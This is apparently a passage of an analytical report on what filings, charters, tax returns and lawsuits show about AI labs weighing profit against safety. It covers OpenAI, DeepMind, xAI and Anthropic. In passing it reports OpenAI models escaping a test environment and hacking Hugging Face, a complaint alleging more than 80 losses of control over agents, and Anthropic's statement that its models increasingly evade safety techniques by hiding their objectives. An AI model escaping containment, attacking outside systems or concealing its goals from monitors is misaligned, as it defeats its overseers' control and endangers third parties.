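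Hedley and the lawyers were less dismissive. They thought the outcome contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially improved on the December plan, mainly because of the safety rule and the committee's approval rights.

In its May letter, OpenAI told Bonta that it was "fully compliant" with its legal obligations and would remain so. LAist reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would keep the nonprofit independent. Jennings said "a long and intensive negotiation" had produced a structure that put safety first, and Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritise safety.

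OpenAI also used discovery in Musk's lawsuit to investigate some of its critics. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who signed Not For Private Gain's statement, revealed in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. It demanded private messages, including some with former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk's case in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Calvin denied that Musk was funding it. A defendant can reasonably ask who is paying for a campaign that helps its opponent, but small groups may hesitate to criticise a company if doing so could expose their private messages.

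In April 2026 Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

### The first year of compliance

*Not For Private Gain* (2026) examined the promises one by one in September. Another critical review, the *OpenAI Report Card*, followed in October and also noted the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board.

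| Promise | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Within a year, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| A majority of independent directors at the company | Altman is the only manager on the board, but Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
| A public report at least once a year | None by September, though the first was not yet due |
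| A contract giving the committee its approval right | Not published |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Nothing about their dates or content |

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

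Kolter was under oath and knew what his committee had done, so his testimony seriously weakens Weissman's claim that no such evidence exists. But he had an interest in showing that the committee does its job, and his quoted testimony doesn't include the dates, reasons or length of the delays. They could have lasted a few days or a few months, and some may have happened before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers take the committee seriously, or that it never asked for a delay they strongly opposed.

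Staffing is a weaker point in the nonprofit's oversight of the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff work on oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation.

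The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates what OpenAI promised when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Clause 13 requires the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the final say if the two disagree. If the committee is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on more. Nine of those eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

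### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, largely from OpenAI's own reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

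These were decisions about how much risk to accept, and they are far more specific than anything in the restructuring documents. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety rule, partly because of them. The timeline could mean that OpenAI was rushing for commercial reasons, but the responders may also have misunderstood what they were seeing. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. The models were still in testing, so the committee's power to halt a release may not have applied, but the committee also oversees safety in model development.

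Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). By 16 November California had sued, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

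The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the nonprofit as defendants. Bonta's lawyers allege a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". They also say OpenAI admitted to their office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The whole complaint is alleged on information and belief, but the figure of 80 is the easiest part to check because the lawyers say it came from OpenAI. The laws cited on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and nuisance rather than charities, so the case may never test clause 8.

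Bonta's lawyers also complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, a regulator with regular access to OpenAI's executives still could not get the internal discussions that would show why the tests continued. OpenAI may have been more forthcoming during the 2025 review, when it needed the state's cooperation.

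### What is still closed

Both states' files from that review remain closed. Bonta's office does not always disclose whether it is investigating. In February 2026, after a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the state's AI safety law, the office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, though it later announced its investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Moelis's analysis and the full terms of the nonprofit's warrant are unpublished. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Outsiders would probably learn little from them about how OpenAI tests its models, because the advisers' job was to value the transaction.

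Records of the negotiations might be more revealing. About two weeks before the deal, Altman assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay in California and expand there, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That promise became the memorandum's first clause, and the introduction refers to jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. California therefore had its own financial reasons to accommodate OpenAI, and Bonta may have accepted weaker safety terms in exchange for the promise to stay. The drafts would show whether he did. If OpenAI struck out a stronger safety clause because of what it would cost, its explanation to Bonta's office could be better evidence of how it weighed money against safety than anything in the final agreement.

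## Company registers, tax returns and charters

Attorneys general have kept their files on OpenAI private, but anyone can read AI companies' filings in public registers. British companies have to publish yearly accounts, but private American companies do not, so the US registers mainly contain the tax returns of nonprofits and the incorporation papers that state a company's purpose and who may vote on which decisions.

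| Register | What it holds | When it arrives | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies House (UK) | Yearly accounts and a directors' report | Up to nine months after the year ends | Auditors, for large companies |
| Form 990 (US nonprofits) | Income, grants, leaders' pay, related companies and a mission statement | Up to ten and a half months after the year ends | An officer signs under penalty of perjury, but the form requires no audit |
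| Delaware and Nevada incorporation papers | Purpose, share classes and voting rights, and later changes to them | Soon after filing | State clerks, for form only |

None of these filings has a line for safety spending.

### DeepMind's losses and profits

Google bought the London lab DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and by 2018 the lab was losing more than that every year. The figures below are for DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's main British company. The 2017 and 2018 results are from BNN Bloomberg, the 2019 results from Bloomberg News' *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), the 2020 results from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and the last two rows from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

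| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | Loss of £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | Loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | Loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | Profit of £44 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | Profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | Profit of £174 million |

DeepMind's 2024 accounts were due by 30 September 2025, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. The directors signed them in July 2025. The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026.

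DeepMind's 2018 accounts listed £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. An independent start-up in that position would have badly needed something to sell. DeepMind had written assurances of financial support. According to its next accounts, a Google company in Ireland waived a £1.1 billion loan, which was more than the lab's combined losses for 2018 and 2019. The waived loan is probably the "capital contribution" of £1,115 million in the 2024 accounts. Without that contribution, DeepMind's debts would have exceeded its assets by £559 million.

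DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue tripled. It gave no specific reason, and ITPro mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting". A lab with no outside customers could move from loss to profit through internal pricing alone.

### Prices set inside Google

All of DeepMind's revenue in 2024 was payment for research from other companies in the Alphabet group, which includes Google. The fees include a profit margin, and everyone who negotiates them works for Alphabet. That year DeepMind's revenue fell by 13% but its profit rose by 54%, because revenue exceeded administrative costs by 19%, up from 10% in 2023. If that figure had stayed at 10%, operating profit would have been about £115 million instead of £217 million. The margin may have widened only because the costs DeepMind shed in 2024 had carried little markup. Either way, DeepMind's profit can double without any change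 in its research or in what customers pay Google for AI.

Under this kind of pricing, spending more on safety can raise DeepMind's profit instead of lowering it. If DeepMind spends an extra £10 million on testing a model and charges the cost to Google at a 19% markup, DeepMind's revenue rises by £11.9 million and its pre-tax profit by £1.9 million, while Alphabet as a whole is £10 million poorer. DeepMind's profit is therefore a very poor guide to whether its managers felt pressure to economise on safety. That pressure would come from Alphabet's executives, through launch dates and allocations of computing power.

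Much of the lab is also missing from these accounts. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the directors wrote that this had "no impact on the operations of the company". At the end of 2024 the company's equipment was worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fixtures. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of less than one megawatt. That is plausible for offices but far too little for training Google's largest models, so the computers must be on another Google company's books.

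DeepMind's costs other than staff fell from £564 million to £102 million in 2024, mainly because other Alphabet companies charged it less. Alphabet may have started to record the same expense elsewhere, so the fall does not necessarily mean a cut in research.

Ernst & Young audited the accounts and tested how Alphabet companies had charged payroll and administrative costs to DeepMind, so the figures are good evidence of what those companies charged each other. But as a subsidiary, DeepMind could lawfully leave out a cash-flow statement, the pay of its key managers and most details of its dealings with the rest of the group. Demis Hassabis ran the lab but was not one of the company's two directors. The directors named competition, new laws and the loss of talented staff as the three main risks, and did not mention harm from a model.

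The British accounts may soon cover even less of the relevant activity. In August 2026 Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

### What staff costs leave out

Staff are DeepMind's largest recorded expense. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported that the company spent £468 million on staff in 2019 and had around 1,000 employees, or roughly £468,000 each. Staff costs had reached £1,012 million by 2024, but the accounts for that year give no headcount from which to calculate a cost per head, because other Alphabet companies employ the workforce and pass on the cost.

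OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Much of that was share awards, whose cost can rise with the company's valuation even if nobody's salary changes.

If OpenAI paid safety researchers about as much as everyone else, the average would be £2.3 million whether five or fifty of those 110 people worked on safety. Even if it paid them more, an outsider could not tell whether it did so because it valued safety or because it had to match a rival's offer. Finding the share of staff who work on safety would take a headcount by team, which British law does not require.

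### OpenAI's nonprofit on paper

The OpenAI Foundation has to file a Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, every year. Altman signed the 2024 return under penalty of perjury on 17 November 2025, but OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether its financial statements were audited.

The nonprofit was tiny beside the business it controlled:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations received | $5.0 million | $4,433 |
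| Grants paid | $2.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $21.1 million | $14.0 million |

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee and spent $14,076 on salaries and benefits, so any substantial salary its leaders earned from OpenAI must have come from another company in the group. The nonprofit's tax return must include the names of related companies and what they paid its leaders, but not those companies' research budgets. Its total assets of $14.7 million clearly exclude the market value of its stake in the business, which was worth about $130 billion by October 2025.

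OpenAI wrote that the grants supported AI alignment and safety research, along with economic projects. Even if all the money had gone to safety, it would have been less than the average cost of employing three of OpenAI's British staff the following year. The nonprofit's grants were also separate from the budgets of OpenAI's own safety teams, which worked for the business.

In the achievements section of its tax return, OpenAI described the business's safety work, including deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about written safety rules. The only spending it reported there was the nonprofit's own $7.7 million, so the return confirms that the business did some safety research but doesn't show how much the business spent on it.

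### The missing "safely"

OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), which covers 2023, described its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A year later the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at The Fletcher School, linked the change to OpenAI's growing focus on profit. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that the company would give less attention to safety as it tried to make more money.

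One innocent explanation is that whoever prepared the return copied OpenAI's standard public description of its mission, which has stayed nearly the same since 2018. OpenAI also kept the old phrase elsewhere in the return, writing that it had formed its Safety and Security Committee in recognition of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

The other deleted phrase, about being free of the need for financial returns, is at least as relevant to money. OpenAI had been selling investors a share of its profits since 2019, so the phrase had been inaccurate for years, and deleting it corrected the tax return. The 2019 decision is better evidence that OpenAI took on financial pressure.

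Altman signed the return about three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring. Within a month, OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its nonbinding mission line and added the attorneys general's safety rule to a certificate that binds its directors. The mission line is also noisy evidence, since *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) counts changes in most of the years OpenAI has existed. The article describes this as the last return on which OpenAI claimed tax exemption, but the Foundation is still a nonprofit and has to keep filing.

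The change proves that OpenAI stopped using the word "safely" when it described its mission to the tax authorities. It would be evidence of a trade-off between money and safety if a draft or an email showed that someone had removed the word to please investors, or if staff had later cited the new wording to justify a cut in testing.

### Anthropic's share classes

A charter's wording matters more than a tax return's because directors have to follow it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, states the company's public benefit purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose covers developing advanced AI as well as doing so responsibly, so a director could cite it for or against a launch.

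Anthropic has divided financial and voting rights among five classes of shares, and it will introduce two of those classes with the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| F (one share, new) | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
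| E (new) | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would not profit from a launch. They do not approve models and could influence a particular release only through the directors they elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

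Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about the Trust long before the S-1. When the company announced the Trust in September 2023, it said the trustees' power to choose directors would grow in stages until they picked a majority. Delaware requires companies to put the special voting rights of a share class in the certificate of incorporation or a related public filing, and the state sells copies. Anyone who bought Anthropic's certificate could look up when the trustees' powers took effect and what could end them. They could also compare successive versions to see whether the company had weakened the Trust without announcing it. They could not check the trustees' independence this way, because the Trust agreement is a private contract that Delaware does not collect.

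### Who can overrule the Trust

In Delaware, a board normally has to propose any change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it. Once Anthropic lists, the Trust will choose most of the board, and the founders' single share will be enough to win an ordinary stockholder vote. The Trust's directors and the founders will therefore be able to block each other on most amendments. This includes an amendment to give up Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware treats as an ordinary amendment unless the company's certificate sets a stricter requirement.

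The Trust's own powers are less secure. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. It also reported that the founders lose their special vote once their holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that.

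If the Trust's directors refused to release a model that would bring in billions of dollars, the founders would need employees' support to override the Trust, because the founders' own share is not enough to remove those directors. Many employees own stock and would gain from the launch, but some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI's dangers. OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's employees would have some formal power in such a dispute.

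If the founders want to wait, impatient public investors cannot outvote them. The founders' special share has no financial rights, so they can sell or give away their other stock and keep their 50.1% of the vote. Shareholders worried about safety would be equally unable to overrule reckless founders.

### xAI's lapsed promise

Musk's company xAI made a weaker commitment and then abandoned it. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business portal, records that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, state law required an outsider to assess xAI's effect on society every year and the company to publish a report.

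In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation without announcing it, according to state records reported in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk had sued OpenAI about three months earlier for abandoning its public mission. The records were public, but few people checked them. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, and Musk's lawyer described it as one in court papers against OpenAI. According to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the filings, and xAI had never published an impact report.

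The group accused xAI of using its status for publicity. The missing reports fit that accusation, but a young company might also have neglected the paperwork or found it a nuisance. xAI's decision to drop the status is stronger evidence than OpenAI's new mission statement because it ended a legal duty. It probably changed little in practice, since critics say Nevada law shields companies from accountability to shareholders. No one has linked the decision to a shorter safety test or a risk xAI would otherwise have refused.

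Charters help identify who could lawfully choose safety over profit. At Anthropic, that will be directors whom the Trust elects, unless the founders and employees override the Trust. At xAI, directors who hold back a profitable model can no longer cite a benefit corporation's duty to justify it. Board minutes and internal messages would show whether anyone at either company has made that choice, but neither Delaware nor Nevada collects them.

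## Stock-market filings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish far more than Delaware requires. Anthropic's S-1 registration statement of 26 October 2026 is the most detailed account of a leading AI lab's finances so far.

### How a company writes an S-1

A company going public usually sends a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff send comments on the draft, asking the company to support a claim, explain a number or add something it left out. The company revises the draft, often several times, before publishing it. Anthropic announced its draft on 1 June 2026, saying that this gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*. It updated its figures on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its shares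 began trading later that month after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

SEC staff check that a filing is complete and clear but do not verify that it is true. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its S-1 that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before publishing its comments and the company's answers, so Anthropic's were not yet due in early December. They could show whether SEC staff asked what the company spends on safety.

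The threat of a lawsuit does more to keep the contents accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which gave many lawyers outside the company reason to ask for proof of its claims.

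Whether information is material depends on investors' interests. If a lab cut a month from its safety testing and nothing went wrong, its lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors did not need to know.

### What "could" means in a risk factor

A risk factor is a passage that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Anthropic's risk factors take up 69,800 words, about 30% of its IPO filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

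Lawyers draft these risk warnings broadly because investors can sue over a risk the company left out but have little reason to sue over one that never materialised. Warnings also protect a company's optimistic forecasts, which courts generally do not consider misleading when specific warnings accompany them. A careful lab and a careless one would therefore both warn that their models might cause harm, so the warning alone does little to distinguish them.

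A filing may also say that something "could" happen when it already has. Facebook warned investors for more than two years that someone might misuse its users' data, though it had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges over this, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let part of a shareholders' suit over the same warnings go ahead. Companies now have more reason to disclose incidents that have already happened, but their lawyers may still write "could" about those they think too small to matter.

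Statements in the present tense are more informative. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It warned that misaligned models could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

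These passages are some evidence that Anthropic accepted risk, since it relies on its models for safety research while finding that some of the techniques for controlling them work less well. Using the models presumably saves time, but the passages don't show that anyone at Anthropic considered a slower method and rejected it because of the cost. It may also allow more safety research than human staff could do alone.

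The best-known warning in Anthropic's S-1 is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's leaders had said this publicly for years, and chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The warning therefore adds little to what was already known about the company's beliefs.

### How much financial pressure Anthropic is under

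Most of the figures below come from Rijo, from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October filing. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 figures, though investors can sue over both.

| Measure | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
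| Revenue | $16.286 billion | $16.956 billion |
| Operating loss | $693 million | $567 million |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Money available at the end | $131.65 billion in cash | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |

Anthropic's net losses came mostly from the rise in its own value. Investors had lent it money through notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe them, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. This non-cash charge made up $72.4 billion of the first-half loss, or about 90%. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

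Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a lab's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. A rough version of that calculation, using figures from the S-1, shows that Anthropic did not need to rush out a model in autumn 2026 to stay solvent. Its revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. If a 90-day delay cost it that much revenue, the loss would be less than 4% of the money it had available at the end of September. Even if all its revenue stopped for a quarter, operating expenses at the third-quarter rate of $17.5 billion would use up about 12% of that money.

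A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz had estimated roughly $800 billion from the October version, which left the total blank. Rijo describes the commitments as spread over about two decades, which averages $45 billion a year, or about two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay whether or not a new model is ready, so it has in effect bet that it will keep growing.

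Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. It also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. These figures show why Anthropic's managers might want to launch quickly, but not whether they have cut testing to do so.

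### Delaying releases and turning down money

According to Sharma, Anthropic told investors that a specialist team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. It decides case by case whether to release a model. Depending on the results, it may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

This passage mainly gives Anthropic legal protection. If a delay loses shareholders money, they will find it hard to argue that the company concealed the possibility. The passage doesn't require caution, though, because "may" commits Anthropic to nothing, so shareholders who think it launched too soon cannot point to a promise.

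Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, this is unusually direct evidence of how Anthropic weighs money against safety, because the company is telling investors that it will not give up its competitive position by slowing down alone. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that slowing down alone would achieve nothing because less careful rivals would take its place.

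He also describes the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without this. A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning about the same process, saying that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework. Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic's business plan may thus depend on the same development that obliges it to take more precautions. If Anthropic later redefined the threshold or delayed applying it, that would be much better evidence about its priorities than anything in the S-1.

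The clearest case of Anthropic giving up business on principle is its dispute with the Pentagon. It rejected a condition that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere.

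Anthropic kept its position after the government began to punish it, which is good evidence that it will accept some financial loss. The size of the loss is unclear, but it cannot have been crippling, because first-half revenue was about 14 times that of a year earlier. The dispute was also about what a customer could do with the models, so it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond if its own testers asked for another month of testing.

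### The missing safety budget

Published accounts of Anthropic's S-1 contain no figures for safety staff, safety research or computing power devoted to safety. Journalists and analysts have searched the filing for far less significant figures, so it almost certainly doesn't include these. Anthropic did disclose its revenue per employee, which was more than $6.6 million by September, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

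Anthropic broke no rule by leaving safety spending out. US accounting standards require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development but not what the research was for. From 2027, a new standard will require listed companies to break down their expenses by type, such as pay and depreciation, so a safety researcher's salary will be reported in the same line as a product engineer's. The SEC requires companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, but not to give the number on each team.

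Companies must disclose a business segment's significant expenses if their top decision-maker regularly receives those figures as part of the segment's results. If Amodei regularly saw a large safety budget in those results, Anthropic might have to publish it. The absence of a published figure suggests that he doesn't, although he could receive one in another report.

Even a company willing to disclose its safety spending would struggle to define it. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow instructions, which customers pay for. A lab can use a test of hacking ability both to identify a hazard and to show its sales team what the model can do. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on research, including $100 million on work whose only purpose is safety and $900 million on training that makes models both safer and more useful. It could honestly report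 that safety receives 2% of its research budget or 20%. A lab that wanted to look responsible would choose 20%. The figure would be useful only if the lab published its definition and kept it the same from year to year.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but the promise was ambiguous. It could mean reserving a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity for the team throughout the four years, or using a fifth of one year's capacity in total, which averages 5% a year.

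If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the promise would imply these shares of the total:

| Time since the promise | A fifth reserved throughout | A fifth spread over four years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 10% | 2.5% |
| Two years | 5% | 1.25% |

Florida's attorney general alleges a figure of 1% to 2%. In the first year, before OpenAI disbanded the team, that would fall short on both readings, but by much less on the second.

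Outsiders could not check any of this, because no public filing covered OpenAI's computing power. To test the promise, an auditor would have needed records of OpenAI's capacity in July 2023, the team's usage, and the quality of the chips. If OpenAI had put the promise in a prospectus, the banks' lawyers would probably have asked for those records, because the banks could be sued if the promise proved false. OpenAI's own S-1 would be informative if it repeated the promise, and perhaps more informative if it left the promise out.

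### SpaceX's listing and OpenAI's draft

OpenAI's S-1 does not appear to be public yet. The company announced its confidential draft on 8 June 2026, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A month later, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. In late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also expected a 2027 listing. OpenAI does not have to publish the draft until it is ready to market its shares, and it can withdraw the filing.

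SpaceX, which had taken over Musk's xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its prospectus covers xAI alongside the company's rocket-launch and satellite-internet businesses. US rules require a company with several lines of business to report results for each in the way its managers review them. Investors can therefore learn roughly what an AI division earns and loses, but the company doesn't have to report testing separately from the division's other costs. A safety matter is also less likely to count as material in a larger company. For example, a $50 million cut in testing might be a serious loss to xAI's safety staff but too small to matter to a SpaceX shareholder.

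Anthropic, by contrast, sells little except AI, so a delayed model or a serious accident would be much harder to treat as immaterial.

### Estimating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's accounts

Some facts about private labs become public through other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Microsoft's filings are the most useful ones for information about OpenAI.

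Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and uses the equity method of accounting, so it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss as its own. Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025. Dividing that amount by Microsoft's percentage stake gives an estimate of OpenAI's total loss for the quarter.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27% after the restructuring in late October 2025 and 32.5% before it, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's share of the loss after subtracting the tax it saved because of that loss. If it saved tax at the federal rate of 21%, its share before tax was about $3.9 billion.

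| Assumed stake | OpenAI's loss, using $3.1 billion | OpenAI's loss, using $3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | $11.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 32.5% | $9.5 billion | $12.1 billion |

The best of these estimates is probably about $12 billion, because the quarter ended before the restructuring and Microsoft's tax saving did not reduce OpenAI's own loss. It assumes that Microsoft bore losses in proportion to its stake, which may not be quite right because OpenAI's investors had capped profits. Part of the loss could also be a paper revaluation like Anthropic's.

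This method fails for the next quarter. Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain in net income from OpenAI, mainly because the restructuring changed the value of Microsoft's holding. Dividing that gain by 27% would wrongly give OpenAI a quarterly profit of $28 billion.

The estimate is still useful as evidence of financial pressure. If most of the $12 billion was cash, OpenAI was spending about $4 billion a month more than it took in, and a long delay would have hurt it far more than it would have hurt Anthropic a year later. The estimate cannot show how OpenAI's managers responded to that pressure.

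### Are the warnings worth more than publicity?

Some critics doubt that Anthropic's warnings and safeguards will constrain anyone. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Few investors will ever qualify in a company this valuable. Under the safety framework, Amodei and another executive usually make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Sharma wants investors to ask whether anyone could uphold that decision even if the company missed a revenue target.

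Chakravorti objects that the S-1 covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits most of the risks to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to explain who checks the AI and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which supports his point. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a disaster that cost the world trillions of dollars would matter to them only up to the value of their shares. The company has no reason to count the remaining losses in a prospectus written for them.

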